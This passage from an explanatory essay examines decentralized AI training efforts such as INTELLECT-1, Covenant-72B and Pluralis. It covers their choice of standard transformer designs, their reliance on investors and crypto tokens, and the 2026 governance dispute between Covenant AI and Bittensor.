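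Even so, Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a data centre. This suggests the company used decentralized training when it needed other people's chips, but preferred a data centre when it could get one.

### Familiar models on unfamiliar networks

Nearly all of these projects built the standard transformer, though one would expect them to build different kinds of AI if slow connections favoured those. Covenant-72B follows the design of Meta's Llama 3, and INTELLECT-1 and Consilience are also ordinary transformers. CrowdGPT uses the same kinds of attention, position markers and layers as most recent open models, and it uses the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3.

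Developers at Nous Research worried that Meta would stop giving its models away, and they wanted a way for the public to make the next one. In a podcast from the investment firm a16z about DisTrO, the Nous Research method for compressing updates, a speaker gave the project's starting question as "What if we don't get Llama 4?"

A familiar model design is also a sensible choice for testing a new network, because developers can compare the result with models of known quality. If the training fails, they have good reason to suspect the network rather than the model. If both were unproven, they would learn much less from a failure, and might struggle to persuade anyone to lend them chips for a second attempt.

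Internet connections influenced some details of model design. Pluralis restricted its layers so that they could send less data, and other researchers have placed the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on separate machines. These changes to the transformer are about as large as the ones DeepSeek made for its slower chips. When researchers found that the usual method required too much communication, they kept the method and found ways to communicate less.

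DeDLOC's volunteers differed from the large companies in the language they chose for their model. Diskin and colleagues had pointed out that, for most of the world's languages, people had trouble finding an up-to-date model. A volunteer project can fill such gaps with a standard design and very little computing power.

All of these trials took place after the transformer had become dominant. Their developers had working code, published training recipes and a clear standard to match. Volunteers in 2005 would have had none of these. The trials therefore show what people build on slow networks when a successful design already exists, which in Arthur's model corresponds to choosing after technology A has gained a long lead.

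### Investors and tokens

Most of the larger projects belong to companies with investors, and several use cryptocurrency. Prime Intellect had raised $5.5 million when it launched in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Prime Intellect (2024) said it planned to let anyone contribute "compute, capital and code" and share ownership of the resulting models. Nous Research coordinates its network, Psyche, through the Solana blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, according to its *Democratizing AI*. Covenant AI's participants earned tokens on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network for AI projects.

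Pluralis hopes to give contributors a financial stake in another way, by preventing anyone from copying the complete model out of the network so that the people who trained it can charge for its use. The fees might pay for larger models than donations could, but the public could not freely download these models, unlike EleutherAI's.

Token rewards change who takes part. SETI@home asked people to lend spare time on computers they already owned. If a token is worth more than the rent of eight B200s, people have a reason to rent them from a data centre, and the network then depends on the same chip owners as everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes companies that want to pay owners of idle gaming PCs to run finished models instead. This needs far less communication than training, but nobody has yet proved that it is profitable.

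The need to attract investors may also help explain the standard designs. A company that has to raise more money can show investors a Llama-style model and its test scores, while results from an unusual method are harder to compare. No one has tested this explanation, and technical reasons alone could account for the choice.

Spreading the machines among many owners doesn't necessarily spread control. Pluralis ran the only service that could admit contributors, and it decided which stage each one worked on. It had practical reasons for this, because too many new machines joining at once could have destabilized the training and someone had to keep out modified software, but it could also have refused any contributor for any other reason.

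Covenant AI fell out with Bittensor within weeks of finishing its model. In April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving and accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of running the network alone while claiming that nobody controlled it. Officially, three people had to manage the network's upgrades together. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's projects and sold tokens to pressure the company.

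Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend the payments and had not forced Covenant out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Bittensor's token lost 15% of its value within two hours of the announcement. Anyone who had rented chips hoping to earn those tokens still owed the full rent.
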